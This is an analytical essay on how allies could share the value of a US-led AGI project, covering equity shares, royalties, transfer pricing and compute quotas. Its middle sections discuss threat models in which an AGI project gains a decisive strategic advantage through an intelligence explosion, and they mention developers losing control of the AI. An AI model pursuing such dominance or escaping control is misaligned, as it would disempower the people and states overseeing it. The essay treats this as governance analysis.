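MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought borrows a lot from Intelsat but assigns fixed shares to the founders, who invest in proportion to their shares. The table applies his percentages to the example project's annual profit of $100 billion.

| Holder | Equity | Annual profit | Main benefits besides money |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent | $52 billion | Votes, the right to buy leading chips, and half of the project's computing on its territory |
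| Eight other founders | 15 percent in total, an average of 1.875 percent each | $15 billion, an average of $1.875 billion each | Votes, the right to buy leading chips, and the other half of the computing on their territory |
| Countries in good standing | 10 percent | $10 billion | Paid API access to models the project opens up, trade in AI products, and promises to respect their sovereignty |
| Later members and investors | 23 percent, sold in stages | $23 billion | Votes and the right to buy chips for countries, but only profits for companies |

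A country is in good standing if it hasn't attacked members or trained very large models without the project's permission. Countries in good standing would also receive a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", though the draft doesn't define a fair share. Countries that break the rules would lose all these benefits and couldn't trade in anything related to AI.

The example ally's 8.3 percent would be more than half of what MacAskill sets aside for all eight founders. A later member could end up with more equity than most of the founders by buying a large part of the 23 percent. MacAskill wants to sell that 23 percent in stages to pay for successive training runs, because he thinks the largest could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

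Countries in good standing split half of their 10 percent equally and the other half by population. If 150 countries with a total of seven billion people qualified, a country of 70 million would receive about $33 million a year from the equal half and $50 million from the population half. That is about $1.20 per inhabitant, so access and trade would be the main reasons to stay in good standing.

None of these shares is permanent, because the draft treaty is an interim arrangement that members would have to replace within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's European members wanted a later renegotiation because everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the American lead in AGI might grow instead. An ally could then have to renegotiate its share just as the profits became large and the host needed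 its help least. The ally should insist that its share continue until it agrees to a new one.

### Buying shares in AI companies

Allies could also buy a share of the profits without a treaty. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) describes a system in which companies develop AGI under government rules, and people and governments worldwide can buy shares in those companies. Bostrom, a philosopher, considers the present situation a partial version of this system, since foreigners can already invest in several of the big American technology companies. He offers the model for comparison with others and doesn't claim great confidence in it.

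His most detailed example has one American company, and a single foreign country might be allowed to own up to 20 percent of it. Shares carry one, ten or a thousand votes, so investors from many countries can share the profits even if only some have much control. The American government keeps the power to block unsafe products but promises not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell.

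*Open global investment comparisons and critique* estimates that share ownership would take months to set up, compared with years for an Intelsat for AGI. Share ownership also relies on familiar property law, and Americans who owned the same shares would lose money if Washington damaged the company. Critics doubt that the United States can credibly promise to respect foreign holdings. Bostrom replies that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still expect the country to honour its financial commitments.

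An ally that buys shares at the market price pays in advance for the profits that other investors expect. If they value the example project at $2 trillion, an 8.3 percent stake costs $166 billion. The ally would gain only if AGI proved more profitable than investors had expected. Buying shares could still be sensible insurance for a country that expected AI to damage its industries, because the shares would probably rise in value if that happened. But buying shares at the market price wouldn't reward the Netherlands, for instance, for supplying lithography machines. To reward the country with equity, the project would have to give it shares.

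Under the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed in 2020, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. The recipients don't have to buy anything. The promise costs the company little when it is made because the company will probably never earn that much. If the clause applied only to profits above 1 percent of world output, which is more than $1 trillion a year, the example project would owe nothing. The clause is also meant to benefit people in general, so an ally that wanted a particular share would have to be named as a recipient, preferably with a much lower threshold.

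### Royalties and equity

The project could pay an ally a royalty, usually a percentage of sales, as if the ally had licensed its contribution to the project. Equity would instead entitle the ally to a percentage of the profit, though it would normally receive cash only when the company paid a dividend. The ally would also own a stake in the company, which it might be able to sell.

Suppose the example project sells $200 billion worth of AI services a year and has costs of $100 billion. A royalty of 4.15 percent of sales then pays the ally $8.3 billion, the same as 8.3 percent of the profit. The two amounts differ whenever profit is more or less than half of sales.

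| What happens | Cash from 8.3 percent equity | Cash from a 4.15 percent royalty |
|---|---|---|
| The project pays out its whole profit | $8.3 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Sales double and costs stay the same | $24.9 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Costs rise by $50 billion | $4.15 billion | $8.3 billion |
| The host taxes the profit at 21 percent | $6.6 billion | $8.3 billion |
| The project sells everything to an American reseller for $100 billion | Nothing | $4.15 billion |
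| The project reinvests its whole profit | Nothing for now | $8.3 billion |
| The project keeps its best model for internal use and sales fall by half | Nothing | $4.15 billion |

Equity is better if AGI becomes extremely profitable, but a royalty is much harder for the host to reduce. An ally that trusted the host completely would choose equity, but a more cautious one might ask for whichever pays more each year, or for a smaller amount of both.

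In the reseller example, the host uses a transfer price, which is the price that one part of a business charges another. The project sells its services cheaply to an American company, which resells them for the full $200 billion. The total profit is still $100 billion, but the reseller gets all of it. The owners of Intelsat could similarly make money outside the shared accounts. An agreement could require the project to charge the price that unrelated companies would agree on, but if nobody else sold a comparable model, the ally would have trouble proving what that price was.

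The 21 percent rate is the ordinary federal tax rate for American companies, but the host could raise it or tax the royalty too. Bostrom notes that the country where an AGI company is incorporated collects most of the tax by default, which gives other countries a reason to prefer a project modeled on Intelsat. Intelsat was exempt from taxation, according to GAO. If the AGI project were also exempt, the example ally would receive $1.7 billion a year more from its equity than under the 21 percent rate.

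### When the project pays no dividend

A project racing to build AGI could reinvest all its profits for years without necessarily cheating the ally. If the project spends $100 billion of profit on new chips and research, the ally gives up $8.3 billion in dividends but owns 8.3 percent of whatever the investment produces. If the investment raises later profits by $20 billion a year, the ally receives an extra $1.66 billion a year once the project pays out the added profits, and recovers the $8.3 billion in five years.

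Allies may never receive dividends, because there may always be a reason to spend the profit on another cluster. MacAskill's draft for Forethought doesn't require a two-thirds majority for decisions about dividends and reinvestment, so the United States could make them alone. A minimum payout would protect the allies. If the project had to distribute at least 40 percent of its profit every year, the example ally would receive at least about $3.3 billion in any year when the profit reached $100 billion.

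Internal use is a harder problem, because the benefits may never appear in the accounts. The host might use the best model to design chips, plan military operations or develop the next model, and sell the public a weaker one. The better the model, the more tempting this becomes. If a model could invent a drug worth $50 billion, the project would have little reason to sell the answer for a few thousand dollars in tokens.

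Allies with equity might benefit from a drug developed using the model. Under MacAskill's draft, the project owns the intellectual property from its work, so they would get part of the income. But if the American navy uses the model to learn how to find submarines, there is no income to share.

Intelsat charged its owners for their own use of the satellites. An AGI project could do the same, but the price would again be hard to set. If the example project sold all 3.5 billion shareable hours for $200 billion, an hour with the model would cost about $57. If the host took half of these hours and paid that price, it would owe the project $100 billion, and the allies would lose nothing. If it paid only the cost of running the chips, about $1.14 an hour, it would owe $2 billion. The agreement would have to set the price of internal use before anyone knew what the best model was worth.

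### What the ally can buy

The main objection to money is that it doesn't help if what an ally needs isn't for sale. In the second half of June 2026, an allied hospital could not have bought access to Fable 5 at any price. An ally paid $8.3 billion a year could still have no way to use the model that an opponent was using against it.

Defenders of revenue can reply that the ally could buy its own chips and defences. If an accelerator costs $50,000, including its share of the building and network, one year's payment would buy 166,000 of them, about twice the 79,000 H100 equivalents that Abecassis and colleagues counted in all the G7 countries outside the United States. At the example project's running costs, operating them would cost only about $1.7 billion a year. The ally could also replace the old software in its power stations, stockpile medicines, strengthen its air defences, or pay for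 a rival AI project with other allies.

The reply is convincing for defences that don't depend on having the best model. It is weaker for computing, because the ally would still depend on American chips and need a good model to run on them. An open-weight model might be enough for many purposes, but the ally would rely on open models staying close to the frontier. The right in MacAskill's draft to buy leading chips would solve only part of this problem.

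Money may also arrive too late, because an ally might have to strengthen its defences years before the project pays its first dividend. The ally could borrow against its future income, but lenders would charge more if they doubted the host would pay. A fixed annual payment from signing would be more useful in the dangerous early years, even if it were smaller than the ally's eventual share of the profits.

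If the ally spent its profits on the project's services, it would get less computing than a direct share would provide. At $57 an hour, $8.3 billion buys about 145 million hours, or 16,600 chips running constantly. This is half of the 33,200 chips the ally would have received as compute hours, because half of what customers pay covers the project's costs. An ally that mainly wanted to use AGI would do better with hours, provided they included access to the current model. If it took money instead, it would need the right to buy that access at the price the host's own agencies pay, because otherwise it could buy only what the host chose to sell.

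## The argument that the value cannot be divided

A host that decides what to sell may withhold the most valuable thing, its lead in AGI. If it does, an ally could spend years negotiating its share up from 8.3 to 10 percent, and that share would still cover only the least valuable part of the project.

The argument is strongest if the host reaches AGI a year before anyone else. The host would use the AGI to develop better AI, and within months it would have systems that can design weapons, run factories and break into almost any network. It would no longer need its allies' money, engineers or electricity. Even if the host kept every promise and its allies still received their hours, tokens and dividends, countries that had joined as partners would now depend on it and could not refuse it anything important.

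### Three claims about division

People who say that AGI can't be shared may mean that it can't be divided, that dividing it would destroy its value, or that its value is positional, meaning that it depends on having more than others do.

Hours and dollars can be divided exactly. Some things can't be, such as a weights file or first place in the queue for a new model, though the host can give an ally a copy of the whole file.

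Other things lose value when they are divided. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu 2005) points out that a monopoly is worth more than the combined positions of several competitors. Suppose the project would make $100 billion a year as the only seller of AGI, but the project and an ally would make $30 billion each if both sold the same model. Giving the ally a copy to sell would then reduce their combined profit by $40 billion a year. Customers, including some in the allied country, would gain from the lower prices, though. The owners could also avoid the loss by keeping a single seller and dividing the shares in it.

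A positional advantage disappears when everyone has the same capability. A navy that can find every submarine has an enormous advantage until its opponents can do the same. If ten states get this ability on the same day, each has a working system, but none is ahead of the other nine. How much the host loses by sharing depends on whom it wants to be ahead of. If it only wants to be ahead of China, it loses little by giving the system to Canada, provided Canada keeps it secure. If it wants to be ahead of everyone, any real sharing reduces the value of what it has.

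The positional claim is the most serious for an ally, because measuring the share in a different unit doesn't answer it. Whether the agreement counts hours, copies or dollars, the host won't willingly give up enough of them to lose its lead.

### From AGI to a decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described how a lead could become permanent. Bostrom, who later proposed the share-ownership model, defined a decisive strategic advantage as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025).

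Bostrom's route starts with an AI that can improve AI. He expressed the speed of improvement as a fraction:

speed of improvement = effort applied to the system ÷ difficulty of improving it

Research effort grows slowly while people do the research, but once the AGI does it, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. Progress then speeds up unless the remaining problems get harder just as quickly. This could cause an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress that ends in superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in practically every field.

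The next step depends on how long the explosion lasts compared with the leader's head start. Suppose the second-place project is six months behind. If the explosion takes three months, the leader finishes before its rival begins. If it takes five years, the rival starts when the leader is only a tenth of the way through, leaving it plenty of time to copy or steal what the leader has learned. A leader that finished far enough ahead could stop others from catching up and become what Bostrom called a singleton, a single authority at the top of the world order.

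Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) applies this reasoning to a project run by governments. Somebody has to decide whose instructions the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board would then also control the systems the AGI went on to build. With superintelligence, the project might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project could later give power back, for example by publishing the weights, but nobody could make it do so. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but claims only that nobody can rule out a very fast, long-lasting one concentrated in a single project.

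For an ally's share to be empty, six things have to be true.

| Premise | What has to be true | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The host can make the AGI follow its instructions | The developers may lose control of it |
| Explosion | AGI leads quickly to superintelligence | Shortages of chips or slow experiments may hold research back |
| Concentration | The project can get there without outside help | It may need equipment that only other countries make |
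| Conversion | Better AI gives the leader economic or military dominance | Factories take time to build, and nuclear weapons may still deter |
| No check | Nobody stops the leader in time | Other states could threaten war or cut off supplies |
| Exclusion | The host keeps the advantage from its own allies | The allies may control part of the project |

Bostrom's argument doesn't need the exclusion premise, because a coalition could also be the singleton. Anyone who concludes that allies would get nothing has to add that premise.

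If the six premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be 26 percent. But they aren't independent. A faster explosion gives other states less time to react and also makes the host need their help less, so someone who expects a very fast explosion can reasonably put the combined chance much higher.

An allied project would make the premise that no one can check the leader more likely to hold. Forethought notes that other countries could keep the balance of power by threatening war, or threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment, until the leader gave them access to the weights. This would be harder if the whole supply chain were inside the project. The Netherlands, for example, could do more than Brazil to restrain an American project from outside, and by joining it would give up some of that ability in return for its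 share.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without threatening anyone. In its 2025 essay, which it calls speculative, Forethought considers whether the leader in AI could simply outgrow everyone else.

Today's economies grow roughly exponentially, so if two of them grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Once machines can do physical as well as mental work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, and the growth rate itself may rise. Forethought illustrates this with the formula:

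Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's output at the start, t is the number of years, and k is a constant. Under this formula, the growth rate is k times the economy's current size, so a larger economy always grows faster than a smaller one. Suppose one trading bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and grows at 3 percent a year, while the rest of the world starts with 40 percent and grows at 2 percent.

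| Years | Output of the larger bloc | Output of everyone else | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69 percent |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86 percent |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98 percent |

A few months later the formula gives the larger bloc infinite output, which is impossible, so the table shows only the direction of the effect. For one country to end up with nearly everything, its economy would eventually have to double every couple of years or faster. As Forethought acknowledges, most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. RAND simulated the American economy from 2025 to 2045 and found that adopting AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. An economy otherwise growing at 2 percent a year would then double in about 12 years instead of 35. That would be extraordinary by historical standards but far too slow for the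 leader to outgrow the world in a decade or two.

Even with accelerating growth, the leader needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise from AI would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

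The leader would also have to survive cutting off trade, since no country makes everything it needs. In Forethought's example, a sudden break reduces everyone's output to a third, but a country that produced more than half of the total before the break still does afterwards. If its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years.

The harder problem is that followers can copy. Chinese engineers reproduced American methods when they built the DeepSeek-R1 model, and any country that buys a robot can take it apart. To prevent this, the host would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. The United States would be poorer for a time in exchange for a larger share of a smaller world economy, so the plan makes sense only for a government that cares more about its relative position than its income.

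The host would also want to use its allies' factories. Forethought imagines American AI directing German workers as they build new kinds of robots in existing German plants. The Germans could keep most of the gains if several American companies competed for this business, but a single AI supplier could charge monopoly prices and take most of them. MacAskill's draft treaty would give an allied AGI project such a monopoly, which is a drawback for the project's members. A German manufacturer might do better buying from four competing American companies than from a project in which Germany held a 2 percent share.

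In the LessWrong thread *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter on the essay expected copying to become much harder once AI systems do the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and foreign intelligence services would have nobody to recruit. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and the others didn't attack it or impose a very strict embargo. Forethought is unsure how strong an effect copying would have after AGI.

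Even an ally inside the winning bloc could later be left behind. If 51 of 100 equally wealthy people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought gives several reasons why this process might stop, and finds two especially convincing: the bloc may share an ideology, such as democracy, and a national government can prevent part of its own country from splitting off. Only the shared ideology would help an ally, because no government has authority over the whole alliance. An ally should therefore care how easily the project could continue without it, even if it is sure the project will win.

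The leader could make a temporary economic lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the energy that doesn't, others couldn't later catch up by copying its technology. An agreement that covered only chips and tokens would give an ally no share of the resources in space.

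### Payments, turns and lotteries

States have often found ways to divide things that looked indivisible. The political scientist James Fearon examined these methods in an article about why states fight when both sides could avoid the losses by agreeing beforehand to the outcome the war would produce.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each state on average, and both prefer any division between $31 and $69. More generally, if one state wins with probability p and the costs are c₁ and c₂, both prefer any division that gives the first state a share between:

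p − c₁ and p + c₂

The same reasoning applies to an ally that could leave the project. Suppose the project is worth 100 if the host and the ally work together, while the host could make 85 alone and the ally could make 3 alone. Any agreement that gives the ally between 3 and 15 leaves both better off. If the main prize is a lead that only one of them can hold, the host can keep the lead and compensate the ally with something else.

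This is a side payment, the first of Fearon's methods. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. States can also link one issue to another, so a host that kept its best military model might offer an ally lower tariffs or a stronger defence guarantee. Side payments would work well for an AGI that was very profitable but not decisive. If the AGI gave the host a decisive lead, the host could later take back or devalue whatever it had given. An ally could reduce this risk by asking for compensation before AGI arrived, in forms that would be useful whoever led, such as air defences or a rebuilt power grid.

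States can also take turns. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who should be king of Spain, and Fearon remarks that nobody thought of letting the candidates alternate. Rotating first access to new models would be much easier, because no tradition forbids it. But rotation works only if the second turn is still worth having. If 90 days of exclusive access to a superintelligence were enough to dominate everyone else, the state with the first turn would have no reason to allow a second.

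A lottery could in principle divide even a decisive advantage. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. An ally with an 8.3 percent chance of leading the project would have, on average, 8.3 percent of the value of leading it. But no American president would accept a one in twelve chance of handing superintelligence to another government, and the machines would still be on American soil if the United States lost the draw. Most allies would also rather have a guaranteed share, since states generally prefer a certain half to an even chance of all or nothing, as Fearon assumes. A lottery would suit smaller decisions, such as which ally gets the next data centre.

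Fearon concludes that indivisibility usually comes from domestic politics and other obstacles outside the issue itself. European rulers once traded provinces freely, but nationalism made this much harder for their successors. Model weights fit his account. Engineers could send a copy to Tokyo within an hour, but a president might be unable to defend the decision to Congress. A decisive advantage is different because its holder can later take back any compensation it gave. Powell (2006) treats indivisibility in general as this kind of commitment problem.

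### Charging allies to withhold a capability

An ally may care less about what it receives than about what its neighbours receive. Economists have studied this situation using the example of nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its territory. Maintaining them would have cost an estimated $5 billion or more a year, and neither the United States nor Russia had any use for them. But both feared that Ukraine might sell weapons or nuclear material to somebody else.

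According to *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996), Ukraine was well paid for agreeing to give up its nuclear weapons. In 1994 it got $350 million in American economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million from President Clinton, while Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. Ukraine thus made money without selling the weapons, and the countries that paid got only the assurance that nobody else would get the missiles.

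In their model, a seller has one object and several possible buyers. Each buyer values owning the object but suffers a loss if another buyer gets it, and the loss depends on which buyer gets it. A buyer can't avoid the loss by staying away from the sale. Suppose the AGI project has an AI model that can plan attacks on air defences, and the host considers giving it to one of three allies, X, Y and Z. The figures are in billions of dollars.

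| Who gets the model | Value to the holder | Loss to X | Loss to Y | Loss to Z | Total for the three allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | none | 9 | 4 | −3 |
| Y | 8 | 7 | none | 5 | −4 |
| Z | 6 | 3 | 6 | none | −3 |
| Nobody | 0 | none | none | none | 0 |

The host announces that it will give the model to nobody if X, Y and Z all pay, but if one refuses, it will give the model to the rival that the refusing country fears most. X would lose $7 billion if Y got the model, so it pays almost $7 billion. Y pays almost $9 billion to keep the model from X, and Z pays almost $5 billion to keep it from Y. The host collects nearly $21 billion and keeps the model.

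The host would earn less by selling the model than by withholding it. X would pay up to $17 billion, because it would gain $10 billion from having the model and avoid the $7 billion loss it would suffer if Y had it. Z would add $1 billion because it would rather X had the model than Y. Y would pay nothing, because X having the model is the outcome it fears most. The host would therefore receive at most $18 billion. Jehiel and colleagues prove that withholding earns the seller the most whenever every possible sale would harm the other buyers more than it would benefit the new owner.

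The three allies end up $21 billion poorer than if the host had never mentioned the model. They could all agree to refuse to pay, but under the terms that Jehiel and colleagues design, any ally that broke the agreement would get the model for slightly less than it was worth to them. The agreement would be stronger if the allies could compensate one another. This is a good reason for allies to negotiate as a group, which MacAskill also advises for countries that want more influence over an American project.

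The threat works only if the allies believe it. A host might hesitate to arm Y just to punish X, since it would have to live with the consequences. Jehiel and Moldovanu consider the case where owners can't bind themselves and can resell the object until a deadline. The final user is then the same whoever owns the object first, but it may not be the one that makes the group best off unless everyone can veto every transfer. Allies that distrust their neighbours might therefore want a veto over transfers of the most dangerous capabilities, even if it meant going without those capabilities themselves.

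The 1996 model also covers only one object, whereas a host can copy an AI model for all three allies at once. The losses might largely cancel out if the AI helped each ally defend as well as attack, but giving it to everyone could be the worst outcome if it helped only attackers.

The Ukrainian case complicates the argument that positional value cannot be divided. The host can't give two rivals the same lead over each other, but it can sell each of them protection from the other's lead and divide the income like any other revenue. The example ally would receive $1.7 billion of the $21 billion, but if it were Y, it would first have paid almost $9 billion. An ally should therefore check what the host might charge it for as carefully as it checks its share.

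### How much a share is worth

Let C be the value of ordinary use, such as software, medicines and office work, and S the value of being ahead. Set the total at 100. If an ally has a share s of the ordinary value and the leader keeps all of S, then:

ally's value = s × C

leader's value, with everyone else's share of ordinary use = (1 − s) × C + S

| Value of ordinary use (C) | Value of being ahead (S) | What an 8.3 percent share is worth | Share needed for 8.3 percent of the total |
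|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 7.5 | 9.2 percent |
| 50 | 50 | 4.2 | 16.6 percent |
| 10 | 90 | 0.8 | 83 percent |
| 5 | 95 | 0.4 | Impossible |

An ally with no part of S loses a tenth of its share's nominal value when C is 90 and nine-tenths when C is 10. In the second case, a better agreement would help little, because raising the ally's share from 8.3 to 10 percent would add only 0.17.

Nobody will know C when the parties sign. If an ally thinks there is a one in five chance that C will be 10 and a four in five chance that it will be 90, its share is worth 6.1 on average. At even odds, it is worth 4.2. An ally would have to be nearly certain of a decisive advantage before it could dismiss its share as worthless.

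The total could also be much larger in the world where S dominates. If AGI multiplied the total by ten, 0.8 percent of it would equal about 8 percent of the original total. A government that mainly wanted better hospitals and higher incomes would be just as well off with either, although its military might be weaker relative to S's. How bad a small fraction is therefore depends on how much the ally cares about its relative position.

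### Replies to the argument

One reply is that most uses of AGI will be commercial, as MacAskill and Hadshar expect. If so, the conversion premise is weaker, because C is large and a lead in AI brings mostly customers. The reply is persuasive for the first years of AGI, when people still have to build factories and persuade hospitals to change how they work. But the growth argument also relies on commerce, so a large C at the start doesn't guarantee that S will stay small. Commercial value can be positional too. Jehiel and colleagues point to markets in which the leading firm or performer serves most customers at low cost and gets most of the income. A shortage of chips should weaken this effect for AI, because the best model can't serve everybody without enough machines to run it.

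Experts in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also disagree about the military side of the conversion premise, specifically whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. If it mainly spread those capabilities, no leader would dominate, and an ally would benefit a lot from early access to defences.

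A different objection, to the exclusion premise, is that states have shared strategic goods with their allies before. The airlift fleet and military satellites are examples, but Intelsat is more relevant. Forethought argues that Washington chose to work with partners because satellites were strategically important, not in spite of it. Washington needed other countries to accept the system and build ground stations. However, none of these goods was decisive.

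Trident is better evidence on this point, because few things are as strategic as nuclear weapons. Britain's 58 missiles are a small part of the American stock, but they give Britain much more than a proportional share of the security, since an enemy that expects to lose its largest cities to a few submarines has little reason to attack. A small force may be enough if it passes the threshold for deterrence. If AI defence worked similarly, an ally could deter an attack without matching the leader's capability. Nobody yet knows whether such a threshold exists for AI.

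The allies could also take part of S directly by sharing control of the project. If the project became a de facto world government, a vote on its board would be a share in that government, and no quantity of tokens would adequately replace it. Forethought recommends fixed voting weights, because a country could otherwise gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens after AGI. MacAskill's Forethought draft gives the allies their strongest voice on major decisions, such as what values the AI should have and when to deploy it. Shared control would also counter the exclusion premise, but only if the allies' votes still counted after AGI arrived.

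The last reply is that an ally may benefit from the host's lead without sharing it. Many countries already live under American nuclear protection and would be less safe if the United States lost its position. This reply doesn't dispute any of the six premises in the table. It attacks the model's assumption that the ally gets nothing from S, and a small change to the formula allows for it:

ally's value = s × C + b × S

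Here b is positive if the host uses its lead to protect the ally and negative if it uses the lead against the ally. With C at 10 and S at 90, the ally's value rises from 0.8 to 5.3 if b is 0.05 and falls to −3.7 if b is −0.05.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that b would be positive. It argues that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing to build it increases the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. War would endanger allies as well as the host, especially allies with project data centres on their territory. If control were lost, the control premise would be false and nobody would have S. If American democracy failed, an ally would be under the protection of a government quite different from the one that signed the agreement.

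An ally might still be right to join, because staying out would not protect it from any of this. Forethought warns that countries shut out of an American project could, at worst, face total disempowerment. But the ally should change what it bargains for as its estimate of S rises. When C is 90, each extra percentage point of s is worth 0.9 and each extra point of b is worth 0.1. When C is 10, these figures are reversed. An ally that expects the host to gain a decisive advantage should therefore trade some of its compute hours for firmer limits on what the host may do to it.

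## Evidence on what is scarce

Whether an ally should give up compute hours for such promises depends partly on what will be scarce. If chips are scarce, the hours are valuable. If older models can't do the work, the ally needs access to the newest one. If the first user gains most of the benefit, the ally needs early access. Today's models provide some evidence on each possibility, though AGI may turn out differently.

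### Spending more on one problem

If spending more on a problem improves a model's answer, a larger quota gives the ally better answers as well as more of them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a relevant test of five models on 68 unsolved problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the result.

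GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and its total rose to five. All the attempts cost over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the original test, for two and a half times as many problems solved. Some of the extra money went to solving the same problems again.

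Extra computing clearly helped with some problems. Astra solved two of the five problems in only one of three attempts each, and at that rate an ally with enough computing for three attempts would solve such a problem about 70 percent of the time. But Astra made 172 attempts at 56 other problems and solved none of them.

The same test suggests that the model matters at least as much as the budget. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, for $47 to $271 each time. The four older models failed at both with a budget of $300. An ally with Astra would have needed only a tiny quota for these two problems. The older models had only one attempt at each, however, and might have succeeded with a much larger budget.

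Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3 percent success rate. At the example project's price of $57 an hour, the ally's 291 million hours would pay for about 55 million attempts. The ally would run out of important mathematical problems long before it used all of its computing.

OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so Epoch used a stand-in that was about half the real price. The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572, so they would have failed with $300 too. Writing proofs in Lean also adds a lot of work. An OpenAI model's 18-page proof of another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, so a model might find a correct argument and run out of money while formalising it. Most of the answers an ally wanted would also be harder to check than a proof.

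By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the test's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs OpenAI published that month. The Next Web reported that the proofs came from an unreleased OpenAI model. More computing may also have helped, but an ally restricted to public models couldn't have used this one, however large its computing quota.

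### What happens to a fixed quota

How long a quota keeps its value depends on how quickly AI gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) examines the cost of running three standard tests in science, competition mathematics and programming. It combines archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. However, the cost of running the best model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and did more reasoning.

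An ally satisfied with last year's results would therefore pay much less for them this year, while one that always wanted the best results would pay more. Roughly half of the measured progress on the science test was associated with higher spending, but the share was much smaller on the other two tests. The figures for the best models rest on only five to seven models per test, and the programming data are too sparse to be sure that prices fell at all.

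In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline. He matched 21,024 posted prices to an estimate of each model's capability. In the November version of his paper, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. Half of the decline happened in two months, and none happened between January and July 2026. Posted prices for the same model fell by only about 7 percent a year. Buyers got more for their money mainly because new models were better than old ones and cost about the same.

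Some of the disagreement comes from what the two papers measure. Zhu's index covers the whole market and counts tokens, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest ways of reaching a score and count every token the model needs to get there. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of completing tasks falls thirteenfold a year. Zhu's data can't be used to test that estimate, and he has withdrawn his earlier result on the cost of a completed task.

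Suppose the host promises an ally a fixed number of tokens each year from a named model, and the tokens would cost $1 billion at signing. The table shows what the ally would pay to get work of the same quality elsewhere.

| Yearly fall in price | Cost after one year | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent (Zhu) | $600 million | $216 million |
| Fivefold (Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure) | $200 million | $8 million |
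| Tenfold (Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure) | $100 million | $1 million |
| Thirteenfold (Epoch AI) | $77 million | $0.5 million |

The named model's posted price falls by only about 7 percent a year, so after three years the host could still claim to be providing about $800 million worth of tokens. An agreement that valued the quota at posted prices would support that claim, even if the ally could buy equally good work for $8 million.

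A fixed amount of money has the opposite problem at the frontier. A budget that pays for 1,000 of the hardest tasks this year will pay for 333 next year if their cost triples, or 56 if it rises eighteenfold. A percentage of compute hours would grow with the project's machines, though perhaps not as fast as the computing that the best results require.

Rising bills might also mean that AI is becoming too expensive to use widely. The philosopher Toby Ord warns that forecasts of AI doing increasingly long tasks leave out the cost. He notes that over seven years, models grew about 4,000 times larger and developers ran them about 100,000 times more often per task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that the bills have risen because the tasks are longer. It estimates that leading models cost roughly 3 percent as much as a person on the longest tasks they succeed at about half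 the time, and that this percentage hasn't risen.

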